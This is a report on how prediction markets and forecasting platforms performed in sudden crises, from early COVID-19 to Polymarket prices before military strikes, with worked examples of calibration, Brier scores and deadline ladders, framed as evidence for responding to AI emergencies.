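# How Forecasting Markets Performed in Sudden Crises, and What That Implies for AI Emergencies

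## Forecasting markets and the demands of a sudden crisis

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens, and nothing if it does not. Traders bet on elections, interest rates, wars and, most of all, sports. Because the price lies between zero and one dollar, people commonly read it as the probability of the event. The University of Iowa opened the first modern electronic prediction market in 1988, for teaching and research. Two newer markets now dominate, according to Lux and Sapozhnikov's *The Wisdom of the Crowds* (2026). Polymarket opened in 2020 and settles its contracts on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Kalshi opened in 2021 under the supervision of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the U.S. derivatives regulator.

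Prices from these exchanges now reach people who never trade. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, note that Dow Jones announced in January 2026 that it would display Polymarket odds in its publications, and that an article in a U.S. Army intelligence bulletin proposed using such odds as leading indicators of security threats. The second use is more demanding because security threats can emerge suddenly. An election has a fixed date and months of polling behind it, but a bank run, a surprise military strike or a flash crash (a collapse of market prices within minutes) leaves only hours or days to respond, and the people who must act cannot wait for enough traders to join the market. The same would be true of an acute AI incident, meaning a harmful or uncontrolled action by an AI system that calls for decisions within hours or days. Past crises of other kinds offer evidence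 on whether a price would help in such an incident, but using that evidence requires knowing what the price measures and what timescale to judge it against.

### How a one-dollar contract works

A hypothetical Polymarket contract on whether a certain bank will fail by Friday would have two sides, Yes and No. Fan and colleagues explain that anyone can exchange one dollar (in practice, a digital token pegged to the dollar) for one Yes share and one No share. When the question is settled, the winning share pays a dollar and the other pays nothing. The two prices therefore have to add up to about a dollar. If they added up to $0.95, a trader could buy both shares and collect five cents without risk. New shares appear when two people disagree. If one offers $0.20 for Yes and another offers $0.80 for No, the exchange pools their money and gives each the share they bid for.

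In a forecasting market, the trader on the other side of a bet is often a market maker, a person or program that continuously offers both to buy and to sell and makes money from the gap between the two prices. No bookmaker sets the odds or takes the other side of every bet.

A trader who thinks the bank has a 30% chance of failing expects a Yes share to pay $0.30 on average, so they would buy it at $0.20. A trader who puts the chance at 10% would sell at that price. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the two balance. The resulting price gives the implied probability, so a price of $0.20 implies a 20% chance that the bank will fail.

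That the balance should fall at the traders' average opinion is less obvious. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out conditions under which it does. In their simplest model each trader has wealth *y* and believes the event has probability *q*. Each maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, a standard description of someone moderately averse to risk. Facing a price π, such a trader wants to hold

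*x* = *y* (*q* − π) / [π (1 − π)]

A trader's demand for Yes shares, which is negative when the trader is selling, rises linearly with the gap between the trader's belief, *q*, and the price, π. When total demand is zero and wealth is unrelated to belief, π equals the mean of *q*. If richer traders hold different views from poorer ones, the price is an average weighted by wealth, which may be an improvement if the richer traders made their money through good judgment.

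Wolfers and Zitzewitz were answering Manski (2004), who asked in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* what justified treating a price as a probability. Manski assumed that traders care only about expected gain and bet their entire fixed budget. The price π then settles where it equals the share of traders who put the event's probability above π, and their mean belief can lie anywhere between π² and 2π − π². At a price of 0.75, for example, three quarters of traders put the probability above 0.75, but the mean belief could be anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.94. Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied that this is the extreme case of their own model. They found that when traders are ordinarily cautious about risk, the gap between price and mean belief is generally very small for prices from 0.20 to 0.80.

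Contracts on sudden disasters, however, tend to trade outside that range, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz found the largest gaps between price and mean belief close to zero and one dollar. At a price of 0.05, Manski's bounds allow a mean belief anywhere from 0.25% to 9.75%. That interval is narrow in absolute terms, but its top is nearly forty times its bottom, and an emergency team might ignore a risk at the low end and call in the night staff at the high end. These findings also concern only what traders believe. If every trader relies on the same mistaken report, the price will match their average belief and be wrong.

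### When the reading fails

Unlike the traders in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, a depositor at the troubled bank has money at stake outside the market. The depositor might sensibly pay $0.30 for a contract they think has a 20% chance of paying $1, because it would pay out just when they lost their savings. Lux and Sapozhnikov say that speculators account for most of today's volume and that thin trading limits this kind of hedging, so it probably distorts prices only modestly for now.

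Tied-up capital matters more for rare events. Suppose a Yes share on some catastrophe within the year costs 0.05 and a trader is sure the true chance is 2%. Correcting the price means buying No at 0.95 for an expected payout of 0.98, a gain of about 3.2% over a year. If a savings account pays 4%, the trader leaves the price uncorrected. Fees also discourage the trade. A one-cent fee hardly matters at a price of 0.50, but here it takes a third of the three-cent gain. According to figures from the venture investor a16z crypto, summarized in Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026), fees in October 2026 totaled $647 million, or roughly 2.9% of the $22.7 billion that traders paid for contracts.

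Some forecasting markets have very few traders. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) found a median of 47 trades over a market's whole life, across 210,608 Kalshi markets up to the end of 2025. In such a market, the last trade may be hours old when the news breaks. Readers often use the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell instead, but if those are 0.03 and 0.15, nobody has agreed to trade at the midpoint of 0.09.

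The usual test of how far these problems distort prices is calibration. If prices are well calibrated, about 70% of all contracts priced at 0.70 should end in Yes. Le found that calibration depends on the subject. At a price of 0.75, Le estimates the true chance at about 89% for political contracts and 69% for weather contracts. Calibration also depends on time, since prices far from settlement are squeezed toward 50%. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found that Kalshi's sports contracts were well calibrated in the middle of their lives but sharply less so as expiry approached. None of Le's six categories isolates sudden crises, so there is no ready correction for prices during one.

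### Three instruments

Ordinary financial markets reflect an event indirectly. Suppose a bank's shares would be worth $50 if it survives and $10 if it fails. A price of $42 then implies a 20% chance of failure, since the $8 discount is a fifth of the $40 difference between the two values. But both values are guesses. If the shares would still be worth $30 after a failure, the same $42 price implies a 40% chance. Interest rates, a general sell-off or one fund's need for cash can also move the share price, and an observer can't tell from the price alone whether it moved for one of these reasons or because of news about the bank. The main advantage of stocks, bonds and oil futures is that they already trade in large amounts before anyone thinks to ask about the event.

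Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open involve no trading. Members submit probabilities, which the site combines into one forecast, and each member is scored afterward. Manski suggested that asking people directly might be better than inferring their beliefs from prices, because a survey shows how widely opinions vary, which can't be seen in a price, and a scoring rule can still reward accuracy. Forecasters also don't need anyone to trade with, so a question with only ten of them can produce a usable forecast. The weakness in an emergency is that nothing forces forecasters to update when the news changes. They only lose some points later if they leave an old probability in place, whereas traders who leave an old offer on an exchange lose money to whoever has read the news.

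It is still hard to tell whether real-money exchanges or other forecasting sites are more accurate. A former chief technology officer of Metaculus reports in Asterisk (2026) that they have too few questions in common for a fair comparison.

### The clocks of a crisis

In the bank example, the first private knowledge comes at 9:00 on Thursday, when the bank's treasurer learns that the regulator will take it over. A newspaper reports the takeover at 15:00, and that article is the first public report if it would satisfy the contract's rules. Official confirmation comes at 8:00 on Friday, when the regulator announces the takeover. The resolution is the exchange's formal decision on Monday that the answer is Yes, after which it pays the holders. Lead time is how far ahead of the first public report, or of official confirmation, a price had moved toward the outcome.

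A price rise on Wednesday would be a true forecast. Traders would have inferred the failure from falling deposits or bad loans before anyone knew of it, and there might still be time to prevent it. If the price rises between 9:00 and 15:00 on Thursday, somebody who already knows may be buying. Outsiders then gain up to six hours, provided they can tell an informed purchase from an ordinary one as it happens. After 15:00 a rise can no longer come before the news, but it can help readers decide whether to believe the news, which could save up to seventeen hours for anyone who would otherwise wait for the regulator.

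Exchanges record when each contract resolved but not when the news became public, so a market's lead over resolution is easy to measure. That lead is useless as a warning. If an event is announced on Friday and the contract has not yet resolved on Saturday, a price of 0.99 that day only reflects the announcement. Fan and colleagues therefore dated events by their first public reports.

Private knowledge, public reports and official confirmation do not always arrive at separate times. A central bank announces its own rate decision, so the report and the confirmation coincide, and with an earthquake, nobody has private knowledge worth trading on. The usefulness of any lead also depends on how long the response takes. Six hours is plenty of time to move a deposit but far too little to add hospital beds.

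### Scoring a warning

Researchers grade forecasts in several ways, including calibration, which compares a market's prices with how often the events happen. Suppose a market prices five questions at 0.60, and three of those events happen. It prices another five at 0.20, and one happens. The market is perfectly calibrated, since three in five is 60% and one in five is 20%.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that did not as 0. A perfect score is 0, and forecasting 50% on every question scores 0.25. Here the first group contributes 3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6² = 1.2 and the second contributes 1 × 0.8² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.8. Dividing the total of 2.0 by the ten questions gives a Brier score of 0.20.

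We can count any price of at least 0.5 as a warning. Precision is the share of warnings that were followed by the event, here three of five, or 60%. Recall is the share of events that had a warning, here three of four, or 75%. Accuracy, which exchanges often advertise, is the share of questions on which the price was on the correct side of 0.5, here seven of ten, or 70%.

With rare events, a market can be accurate without meeting the other demands of a crisis. For example, two markets might price the same 100 questions about possible disasters, of which 95 resolve No. Market A prices every question at 0.05. Market B prices ten at 0.60, including all five disasters that happen, and the other ninety at 0.02.

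| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Recall | 0% | 100% |
| Precision | no warnings given | 50% |
| Brier score | 0.048 | 0.026 |

Accuracy figures alone don't show whether a market can distinguish a disaster from a quiet week. A hypothetical Market A could be perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score that looks excellent, yet never make that distinction. Market B could raise five false alarms, miss no disasters, and look equally good on accuracy. Real accuracy figures can mislead in the same way. Polymarket reported in March 2025 that its prices were 90.4% accurate one month before resolution, but Fan and colleagues point out that 74% of the Yes/No markets it had settled by September 2026 resolved No, so always answering No would have scored 74% on those.

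The 0.5 threshold is conventional and strict. If a precaution costs $1 million and would avert a $20 million loss, it is worth taking at any probability of that loss above 5%. A jump from 0.01 to 0.20 is then a good alarm, but recall at 0.5 would count it as a miss.

### The size of the exchanges, and what a crisis asks of them

Prediction market contracts with a face value of $123.6 billion changed hands in October 2026, a monthly record, according to a16z crypto. Traders paid much less, $22.7 billion, because face value counts every share at the dollar it might pay out, even if it was bought for five cents. Kalshi, the larger of the two leading exchanges, handled 80.5% of the trading in one $19.46 billion week, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026).

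Very little of this money is bet on crises. Roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume is sports betting, according to the Asterisk essay. The essay also identifies 2,821 markets across both exchanges that track risks such as military strikes, disease outbreaks and bank failures, with a median trading volume of $82,000. A total in the billions therefore gives almost no indication of how much trading there is in the contract a worried official would want to look up.

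That contract is useful only if several conditions hold. Someone must have listed the question with a deadline that fits the emergency, or with a range of deadlines. People who know something, or who reason well from public evidence, must be willing and allowed to trade so that the price reflects their information. Someone must also be ready to trade with them, just when market makers are most exposed to adverse selection, meaning losses from trading with people who know more. Readers must be able to tell a likely event from an imminent one and a stale quote from a current one. Finally, the exchange must settle the outcome in a way that traders could foresee. If traders doubt that the rules will track what actually happened, the price will reflect that doubt as well as the chance of the event, and an outsider who sees a price of 0.40 cannot separate the two.

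## Early COVID-19: late questions and slow updating

Traders had almost nowhere to bet on a new virus in January 2020, because neither Kalshi nor Polymarket had opened. The closest thing to a traded pandemic contract was a World Bank bond whose investors lost money if an outbreak met certain thresholds. Evidence of what people expected in the first weeks of COVID-19 therefore comes mostly from forecasting platforms, a paid panel of forecasters, surveys of epidemic modelers and the stock market.

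According to the chronology in *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19* (Ramelli and Wagner, 2020), the World Health Organization (WHO) received the first reports of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on December 31, 2019. Chinese health authorities confirmed on January 20 that the virus passed between people. The WHO declared an international public health emergency on January 30 and called the outbreak a pandemic on March 11. The January declaration was a formal step under international health rules, but the term "pandemic" had no legal force. A forecast made two weeks before the March announcement would still have come almost a month after the January declaration.

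### Questions that stopped too low

Metaculus opened an early question, *How many human infections of the 2019 novel coronavirus* (2020), on January 19, the day before China confirmed human-to-human transmission. Forecasters spread their probability over the number of infections that would occur before 2021, on a scale that ended at 100,000, with one open-ended category for anything larger. When forecasting closed on February 10, 74 people had taken part, and their combined forecast put a 78.9% probability on more than 100,000 infections.

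So the forecasters expected the outbreak to grow, but a reader could not tell whether they expected 150,000 infections, which a hospital could ignore, or a billion. The 78.9% is the closing value, from eleven days after the WHO declared an emergency, so it does not show what they thought in January.

On January 27 Metaculus added a second question, *How many infections of COVID-19 will be estimated to have occurred* (2020), with a scale from 50,000 to 1 billion. The 330 forecasters' final median was 331 million, and they gave a 28.8% probability to a number above 1 billion, which turned out to be correct. The median was at least three times too low, but it indicated the scale of what was coming, which no forecast on the first question could have done. However, this median dates from March 28, when the question closed and much of Europe was already under lockdown. Metaculus did not settle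 the question until January 2022.

Good Judgment Open, the public site of the forecasting firm Good Judgment, offered a short list of answers instead of a continuous scale, and here too the counts passed the highest answer. On February 21, when the WHO's latest count stood at 2,009 deaths, the site asked how many the WHO would report by June 1. The highest answer was "More than 5,500." Deaths passed that number by March 15, so the question closed eleven weeks early, and its forecasters had no further reason to estimate the June count. On March 26, when Britain's case count was 8,081, the site asked what it would be on June 1. The highest answer began at 145,000, which was 18 times the current count, compared with less than three times in the February question. Cases still passed it on April 26.

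When question-writers chose the possible answers, they were already forecasting the range of outcomes, before the crowd made any forecasts. They seem to have started from the latest count and added what looked like a generous margin above it. Their choices may also have influenced which outcomes forecasters thought were reasonable, though nobody ran the comparison that would show this.

Other questions came too late to warn of the event they concerned. On February 14, two weeks after the WHO declared an emergency, Good Judgment Open asked whether the declaration would still be in effect on May 6. There was no general shortage of forecasts. *Prediction Tools Can Save Lives in the COVID-19 Crisis*, by Aguirre, Laughlin and Dempsey, reports more than 18,000 predictions on Metaculus's COVID-19 questions in the months after late January. Aguirre and Laughlin co-founded Metaculus.

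### The 3% forecast

One question did have a range that reached the outcome. On January 28, Good Judgment Open asked *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus* (2020) the WHO would have reported by March 20, with five possible answers from fewer than 10,000 to more than 200,000. The WHO had reported 2,798 cases the day before, so the count would have to double about 6.2 times in 53 days, or once every 8.6 days, to reach 200,000. That growth was plausible in January. Between January 27 and February 9, according to another Good Judgment Open question, reported deaths rose from 80 to more than the 774 that SARS had caused in 2002–03, doubling about every four days.

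The WHO's count passed 200,000 on March 19. (By then the site also had to decide what to do when the WHO began including patients diagnosed without a laboratory test.) *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex, is the best-known judgment on how forecasters did. It says that on February 20 "Tetlock's superforecasters" gave this outcome a 3% chance. *New blog*, by the Winton Centre, a risk-communication group at Cambridge, gives the same figure and adds that the forecasters saw no reason to change it two weeks later. It attributes the figure to "a group of Philip Tetlock's superforecasters" without giving the group's size.

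Good Judgment, co-founded by the University of Pennsylvania psychologist Philip Tetlock, has a selected, paid panel of professional superforecasters. According to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that commissioned COVID-19 forecasts from them, they came from the most accurate 1–2% of participants in government-funded tournaments between 2011 and 2015, and later from the top handful on the public site. The 3% was this panel's forecast, not that of the 831 people who answered the public question. The public crowd's final forecast put 100% on the correct answer, but it dates from when the outcome was known, so it doesn't show what the crowd expected in February.

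The consulting firm Eurasia Group published the professional panel's forecasts on Fridays, and its figures fit the Winton Centre's account. *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), dated March 13, reported that the panel gave an 86% probability to a count between 100,000 and 200,000, down from a peak of 96% in early March. The panel raised its probability of a count above 200,000 to 13% after the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic. The count passed 200,000 six days after the report.

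In TIME's *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19* (2020), Tara Law listed the same forecast, of 100,000 to 200,000 cases, as part of the panel's good record, noting that the world had reached 200,000 one day early. But a 3% probability that the count would exceed 200,000 gets a Brier score of 0.94, and 13% gets 0.76, both worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

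One bad score cannot show that 3% was unreasonable, since events with a 3% chance do happen. The panel's other forecasts give more reason to suspect slow updating. On March 6, Eurasia Group reported that the superforecasters still saw a 51% chance that the euro area would avoid a quarter of shrinking output through the end of 2020, down from 78% in early February. Output fell in both of the first two quarters. The panel's probability of a U.S. recession rose from 18% in January to 36% in March, according to Good Judgment's *Will coronavirus cause a US recession in 2020*. In each case the forecasters moved in the right direction but not far enough. However, these mistakes were not independent, because anyone who underestimated the virus would have made all of them.

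### Why recent counts misled

Arithmetic like that in Eurasia Group's March 13 note probably kept the forecasts low. The WHO had reported 125,288 cases by March 12, about 7,000 more than the day before, and the previous day's increase had been 5,000. Eurasia Group estimated that at that rate the total would be around 190,000 on March 20, and said that wider spread and more testing could easily push it past 200,000.

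A straight line was a poor guide because the world total combined two different outbreaks. By February 20, China had reported about 75,000 cases and its count was leveling off. The rest of the world had reported about 1,000, but that number was growing fast. Suppose, in round figures, that China's count stays at 80,000 while the other 1,000 cases double every four days. The last column below gives the straight-line forecast, which repeats the latest day's increase for every remaining day.

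| Day | Cases outside China | World total | Straight-line forecast for day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 81,000 | 85,000 |
| 7 | 3,400 | 83,400 | 95,000 |
| 14 | 11,300 | 91,300 | 117,000 |
| 21 | 38,100 | 118,100 | 160,000 |
| 28 | 128,000 | 208,000 | |

The total rises by only 13% over two weeks, and someone watching it would think the epidemic was nearly over. Even a week before the end, the straight line falls almost 50,000 cases short.

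Even when forecasters know that growth is exponential, small errors in the doubling time compound into large errors in the total. If cases outside China double every five days, the total on day 28 is about 129,000, but if they double every three days, it is about 725,000. A forecaster who could not tell these rates apart in late February, and who also thought containment might work, should have spread probability widely over the answers. Giving only 3% to everything above 200,000 required much more confidence about the growth rate than anyone could have justified. Testing added more uncertainty because the question was about reported cases, and a country that expands its testing finds infections that are already weeks old.

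### What epidemic modelers expected

The superforecasters were generalists, but McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed specialists for *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*. They invited 72 researchers who had spent much of their careers building or interpreting models of infectious disease, and 41 took part in at least one of thirteen weekly surveys between February 18 and May 11, 2020. Between 15 and 22 answered in any given week. Each survey opened on a Monday, closed the next day, and asked, among other things, how many U.S. cases there would be by the end of that week.

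In the early surveys each expert gave a smallest, a most likely and a largest number. McAndrew and Reich turned the three into a triangular probability distribution that peaked at the most likely value, then averaged the distributions with equal weights:

*f*(*x*) = (1/*E*) Σ *f*ₑ(*x*)

Here *E* is the number of experts and *f*ₑ is the distribution of expert *e*. Averaging the distributions preserves the experts' disagreement. If one expert expects 1,000 to 2,000 cases and another expects 4,000 to 8,000, the combined forecast covers both ranges, whereas an average of their best guesses would fall between the ranges, where neither expert expects the count to be.

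In the first four surveys, the last of them on March 9, the median of the combined forecast was on average 51% below the number of cases reported at the end of the week, less than seven days later. In the other nine surveys, the average error was 2.5%. The improvement coincided with weekly feedback on past forecasts, which began on March 9, but the experts were also getting more data by then, so the feedback may not have caused it.

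Yet the combined 90% interval contained the true number in all thirteen weeks. This is thin evidence for McAndrew and Reich's interpretation that the intervals were perhaps too wide. If the weeks were independent, correctly sized 90% intervals would contain the true number in all thirteen about a quarter of the time. The intervals did compensate for medians that were too low. A health department that planned for the top of the interval in early March would have been ready, whereas planning for the median would have prepared it for half the cases it got.

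In a survey on March 16–17, experts forecast the number of confirmed U.S. cases on March 29. Their average guess was 20,000, but the actual number was 122,653, according to the online magazine UnHerd. Only three of the experts had included a number that high in their worst case. If cases double every three days, a forecast that is six times too low is about eight days behind the epidemic.

Part of the trouble was that nobody knew how many people were already infected. The experts' combined median estimate of the share of infections that tests had detected was between 6% and 16%. Three of four models fitted in early 2021 gave much higher infection totals, by a factor of 100 to 1,000 in early March 2020. In a University of Cambridge survey of 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020, both groups also substantially underestimated the pandemic, though the experts did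 so by less.

The modelers did better on longer-range forecasts. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, they gave a 66% chance that U.S. deaths would exceed 100,000 by the end of the year, and almost even odds that they would exceed 250,000. The reported total was 336,802. A computer model that the federal government used in late March predicted 81,000. McAndrew and Reich sent the results to state and federal health agencies each week, so a useful warning did reach officials, although it came after the WHO had called the outbreak a pandemic.

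### Individual shares and the whole index

Stock traders could react to the virus without waiting for someone to write a forecasting question. Ramelli and Wagner studied the shares of companies in the Russell 3000, an index that covers about 98% of the value of U.S. public companies. For each stock, they used 2019 prices to estimate how it normally moved with the market, then subtracted the return this predicted from its actual return in early 2020. The difference, called the abnormal return, shows whether investors were lowering a company's value relative to others, even when the market as a whole was rising.

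They found that between January 2 and February 21, companies with more exposure to China did worse than others in the same industry. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with abnormal returns 2.1% lower, and a similar increase in the share of revenue from abroad with a further 1.64% reduction. Some of these differences appeared before January 20, when the authorities had not yet confirmed human-to-human transmission and no U.S. company had discussed the virus on a conference call with investors. United Airlines was the first, on January 22.

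The market as a whole did not react until much later. Alexander dates its all-time high to February 12, which is correct for the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies. The broader S&P 500 reached its record close on February 19, twenty days after the WHO declared an emergency. The steep fall began on Monday, February 24, after Italy reported its first deaths from the virus and locked down almost 50,000 people over the weekend.

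Whether markets led officials here depends on which official act is used for comparison. The index fell 25 days after the WHO declared an emergency and 16 days before it used the word "pandemic". A government's public decision set off the fall, so it is better described as a quick reaction to officials than as a forecast of what they would do.

The January differences between firms are a more plausible early signal, but Ramelli and Wagner say only that it is "conceivable" that sophisticated investors acted on news from China. The period before January 20 contains only twelve trading days and includes the signing of a U.S.–China trade deal on January 15, which should have helped exporters to China and so may have hidden some of the virus's effect. Researchers also extracted the signal afterward, from thousands of prices. A 2% gap between groups of companies is invisible in any single share,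 which can move that much in a day for no evident reason. An official who had noticed the gap would have learned that investors were worried about business in China but, with the index still setting records, would naturally have concluded that they expected the damage to stay there.

A stock index is a poor way to detect changes in a small risk. Suppose investors believed that a pandemic would cut share prices by a third, roughly as much as they fell between February 19 and late March. If they raised its probability from 1% to 10%, the index should fall by 3%. Falls of that size happen for many reasons, so an observer could mistake a tenfold increase in the danger for ordinary market movement.

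### Whether a 10% chance was enough

Alexander's essay is mainly about how people responded to the probabilities they had. He accepts that predicting the pandemic in mid-February was very hard, and says he failed to do it himself. But he criticizes journalists and officials for treating "probably not a disaster" as a reason to do nothing, when even a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale should have been the headline. He compares this with a survey he once ran on a forum where many members had paid to have their brains frozen after death. Frequent users put the chance of being revived at 12%, while a control group with no interest in the procedure put it at 15%. The people who paid were no more optimistic than the control group, but had decided that a small chance was worth the price.

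*A failure of prediction?*, an unsigned post from 2020, argues that any estimate below 5% in early February was avoidably low, because the virus had many ways to escape and containment had to block them all. It cites the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, who said on February 4 that his team thought only one in four cases outside China was being detected. The post was written with hindsight, but Ferguson's estimate was public at the time.

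Alexander's 10% is also his own illustration, not a forecast he found. The superforecasters' 3% was the chance of at least 200,000 reported cases by March 20, and a severe pandemic could easily have arrived with fewer reported cases by then. Their view of the virus therefore implied a chance of a pandemic higher than 3%, though nobody can say by how much.

The break-even probability for a precaution, its cost divided by the loss it would avert, differs widely from one measure to another. With invented but not absurd figures, three measures might compare like this:

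| Measure | Cost | Loss averted if the pandemic comes | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy test kits and masks | $1 billion | $50 billion | 2% |
| Quarantine arriving travelers | $20 billion | $250 billion | 8% |
| Close schools and offices | $400 billion | $1,000 billion | 40% |

At 3%, a government should buy the test kits. At 10% it should also quarantine travelers, but closing schools and offices would still not be worth the cost. Alexander goes further and says that quarantine and social distancing would have been worthwhile if they had "a 10 or 20 percent chance of averting catastrophe." That requires more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, because the measures might fail. If they work half the time, a 10% risk gives them only a 5% chance of averting anything. His argument justifies cheap preparations at almost any probability that forecasters gave in February, but it justifies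 expensive ones only with assumptions about cost and effect that he does not supply. The danger of delay strengthens his case. If infections double every four days, a government that waits twelve days for better evidence faces eight times as many.

*False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) asks what a prudent president would have done differently if intelligence briefings in the fall of 2019 had raised the estimated probability of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. On the figures above, the president would have taken two of the three measures instead of none.

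If officials act on 10% forecasts, nine alarms in ten will be false, even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Ten traveler quarantines would still bring a net gain, costing $200 billion and averting $250 billion in losses, but officials would have to defend nine of them to a public that saw nothing happen. Alexander discusses one such case from 2014, when the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned about Ebola and repeated an official projection of a million cases by the end of the year, but there were only about 30,000. He does not count this against her, partly because the alarm may have helped contain the disease and partly because she said only that it might happen. Both points are fair, but together they would excuse any false alarm. To judge whether someone's warnings are worth heeding, one needs a probability for each warning and a record of how often the events followed.

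Tetlock and colleagues give approximate figures from forecasting tournaments for the trade-off between missed events and false alarms. Superforecasters who set their alarm threshold to catch 50% of events would also raise alarms for 16% of non-events. To catch 84% of events, they would raise alarms for 50% of non-events. For ordinary forecasters, the corresponding false-alarm rates are 31% and 67%. Suppose that two of every hundred worrying outbreaks become pandemics. At the threshold that catches half of events, superforecasters would catch one of the two and raise about 16 false alarms, so about 6% of their alarms would be correct. Ordinary forecasters would also catch one but raise about 30 false alarms, so about 3% of theirs would be correct. Better forecasting would roughly halve the number of false alarms, but most alarms would still be false.

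Tetlock and colleagues consider the choice of threshold a value judgment that belongs to policymakers, while forecasters should supply the probabilities. That division works only if the forecasters can tell a 1% risk from a 10% one. The tournaments that established the superforecasters' reputation used questions that experts had judged to have between a 10% and a 90% chance of a yes. Tetlock and colleagues wrote that, as of 2022, nobody had tested whether the same methods produce teams that can cope with rarer and more extreme events.

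## Unscheduled events: do prices move before the first public report?

Polymarket traders have bet on hundreds of military strikes, ceasefires and other turning points in conflicts, most of which had only a small chance of happening in any given week. Their prices provide some of the evidence on rare events that Tetlock and colleagues found missing in 2022. To judge how well those prices warned of events, we need to know the hour each event became public, which Fan and colleagues determined for 208 events.

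### Dating the events

Fan and colleagues began with 3,686 markets on geopolitical conflicts and kept the 751 that resolved Yes and that a single report could settle, such as a report that a strike had taken place. These markets covered 509 events, since one event often settles several markets. They then kept only onsets and turning points whose timing matters to the hour, and dropped elections, official statements and anything scheduled in advance, which left 256 events.

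For each event, an AI agent with web search looked for the earliest report that would satisfy the contract's rules. Its two independent searches agreed to within five minutes only about half the time. When they disagreed, a third search compared the two answers and either chose one or looked for an earlier report. The researchers also checked the times for the first 200 events by hand. They discarded 47 events whose times still differed by more than six hours or conflicted with the market's own record. They also discarded one event because its question asked whether something would *not* happen.

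For comparison, the paper used 51 interest-rate decisions by five central banks, whose dates traders know well in advance. For each event, it followed the contract with the largest trading volume among those that resolved Yes, and counted a price of at least 0.5 as a correct prediction.

### The last week before the news

| Time before the first public report | Unscheduled events priced at 0.5 or more | Central-bank decisions priced at 0.5 or more |
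|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 43% | 98% |
| One day | 56% | 100% |
| Six hours | 64% | |
| One minute | 78% | |

The 56% is 109 of the 193 events whose main contract was already trading. The seven-day figure covers only 132 events, because the main contract for the other 76 opened in the final week. If events whose main contract had not yet opened count as misses, prices gave a week's warning of about 57 of the 208 events (27%). Questions that open late also weakened the early COVID-19 forecasts, and they remain a problem even on an exchange that has listed more than two million markets.

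Some of the movement in the last six hours may come from dating errors. If a price jumps at 12:00 because of a report that the agent missed, and the agent dates the event to 15:00, the jump looks like foresight. Among the 126 events whose two searches agreed within six minutes, the share priced at 0.5 or more rose from 67% to 75% in those six hours, compared with 64% to 78% in the full sample. The remaining net rise of eight percentage points might reflect private knowledge or public hints too vague to satisfy the contract's rules.

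The median price one day ahead varied widely by type of event. It was 0.97 for 61 talks, meetings and calls, 0.76 for 18 sanctions and diplomatic measures, and 0.32 for the 49 military strikes and the 22 ceasefires. After adjusting for volume, deadline and the age of the contract, talks still traded 0.37 higher than strikes, and trading volume had no detectable effect. People who plan a meeting usually announce it, whereas an attacker wants surprise. Fan and colleagues cite a 1999 argument by the political scientist Erik Gartzke that private information and incentives to bluff make the start of a war unpredictable, and a 2017 finding by Thomas Chadefaux that bond markets tended to underestimate the risk of war until it began.

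Traders could have been well calibrated despite a median price of 0.32 before strikes, because even a well-calibrated market can have a recall of zero. Recall also depends on the contract's deadline. One day before the first report, the median price was 0.10 for contracts due to expire within a day after the report and 0.78 for those with at least 90 days left after it. Across 72 events that each had contracts with several deadlines, the median price was 0.43 for the nearest deadline and 0.72 for the farthest.

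### Reading a deadline ladder

Polymarket listed contracts on whether the U.S. would strike Iran by each of 63 deadlines in 2026, a set called a deadline ladder. On February 21, a week before the strike, the February 28 contract traded at 0.20, March 31 at 0.63 and December 31 at 0.75. A strike by one deadline also meets every later one, so the difference between two prices is the implied chance that the strike falls between those deadlines.

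| Period | Chance of a first strike in it | Chance per day, if none has come yet |
|---|---|---|
| February 21–28 | 20% | 3.1% |
| March | 43% | 2.5% |
| April–December | 12% | 0.14% |
| No strike in 2026 | 25% | |

The last column assumes that the daily chance stays constant between two deadlines. Fan and colleagues use the same assumption to read the ladder at dates for which no contract exists. If *S* is the probability that no strike has yet happened, then between deadlines *d*₁ and *d*₂

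*S*(*s*) = *S*(*d*₁) × [*S*(*d*₂) / *S*(*d*₁)]^((*s* − *d*₁)/(*d*₂ − *d*₁))

March 7 is 7 days into the 31-day gap between the February and March deadlines. The chance of no strike by then is 0.80 × (0.37/0.80)^(7/31), or 0.67, so the chance of a strike by March 7 is about 0.33.

Taken together, the contracts show that traders thought most of the danger lay in the next five weeks. The December contract alone would have shown only that they thought a strike was likely, and the February contract that they thought it unlikely within the week. Economists Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz used a similar method in 2003, estimating the risk of war by various dates from contracts on the removal of Saddam Hussein that expired on those dates.

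The ladder's record over the whole winter was worse than its record on February 21. In mid-January the January 31 contract rose to 0.78, but no strike came that month. The February 28 contract stood at about 0.6 on January 30 but at only 0.07 on the day before the strike. Only three of the 19 contracts that the strike would settle as Yes were above 0.5 that day, and all three had deadlines at least a month away. An official who treated a price of 0.5 on a contract with a near deadline as an alarm would have been alerted in January but not in the week before the strike.

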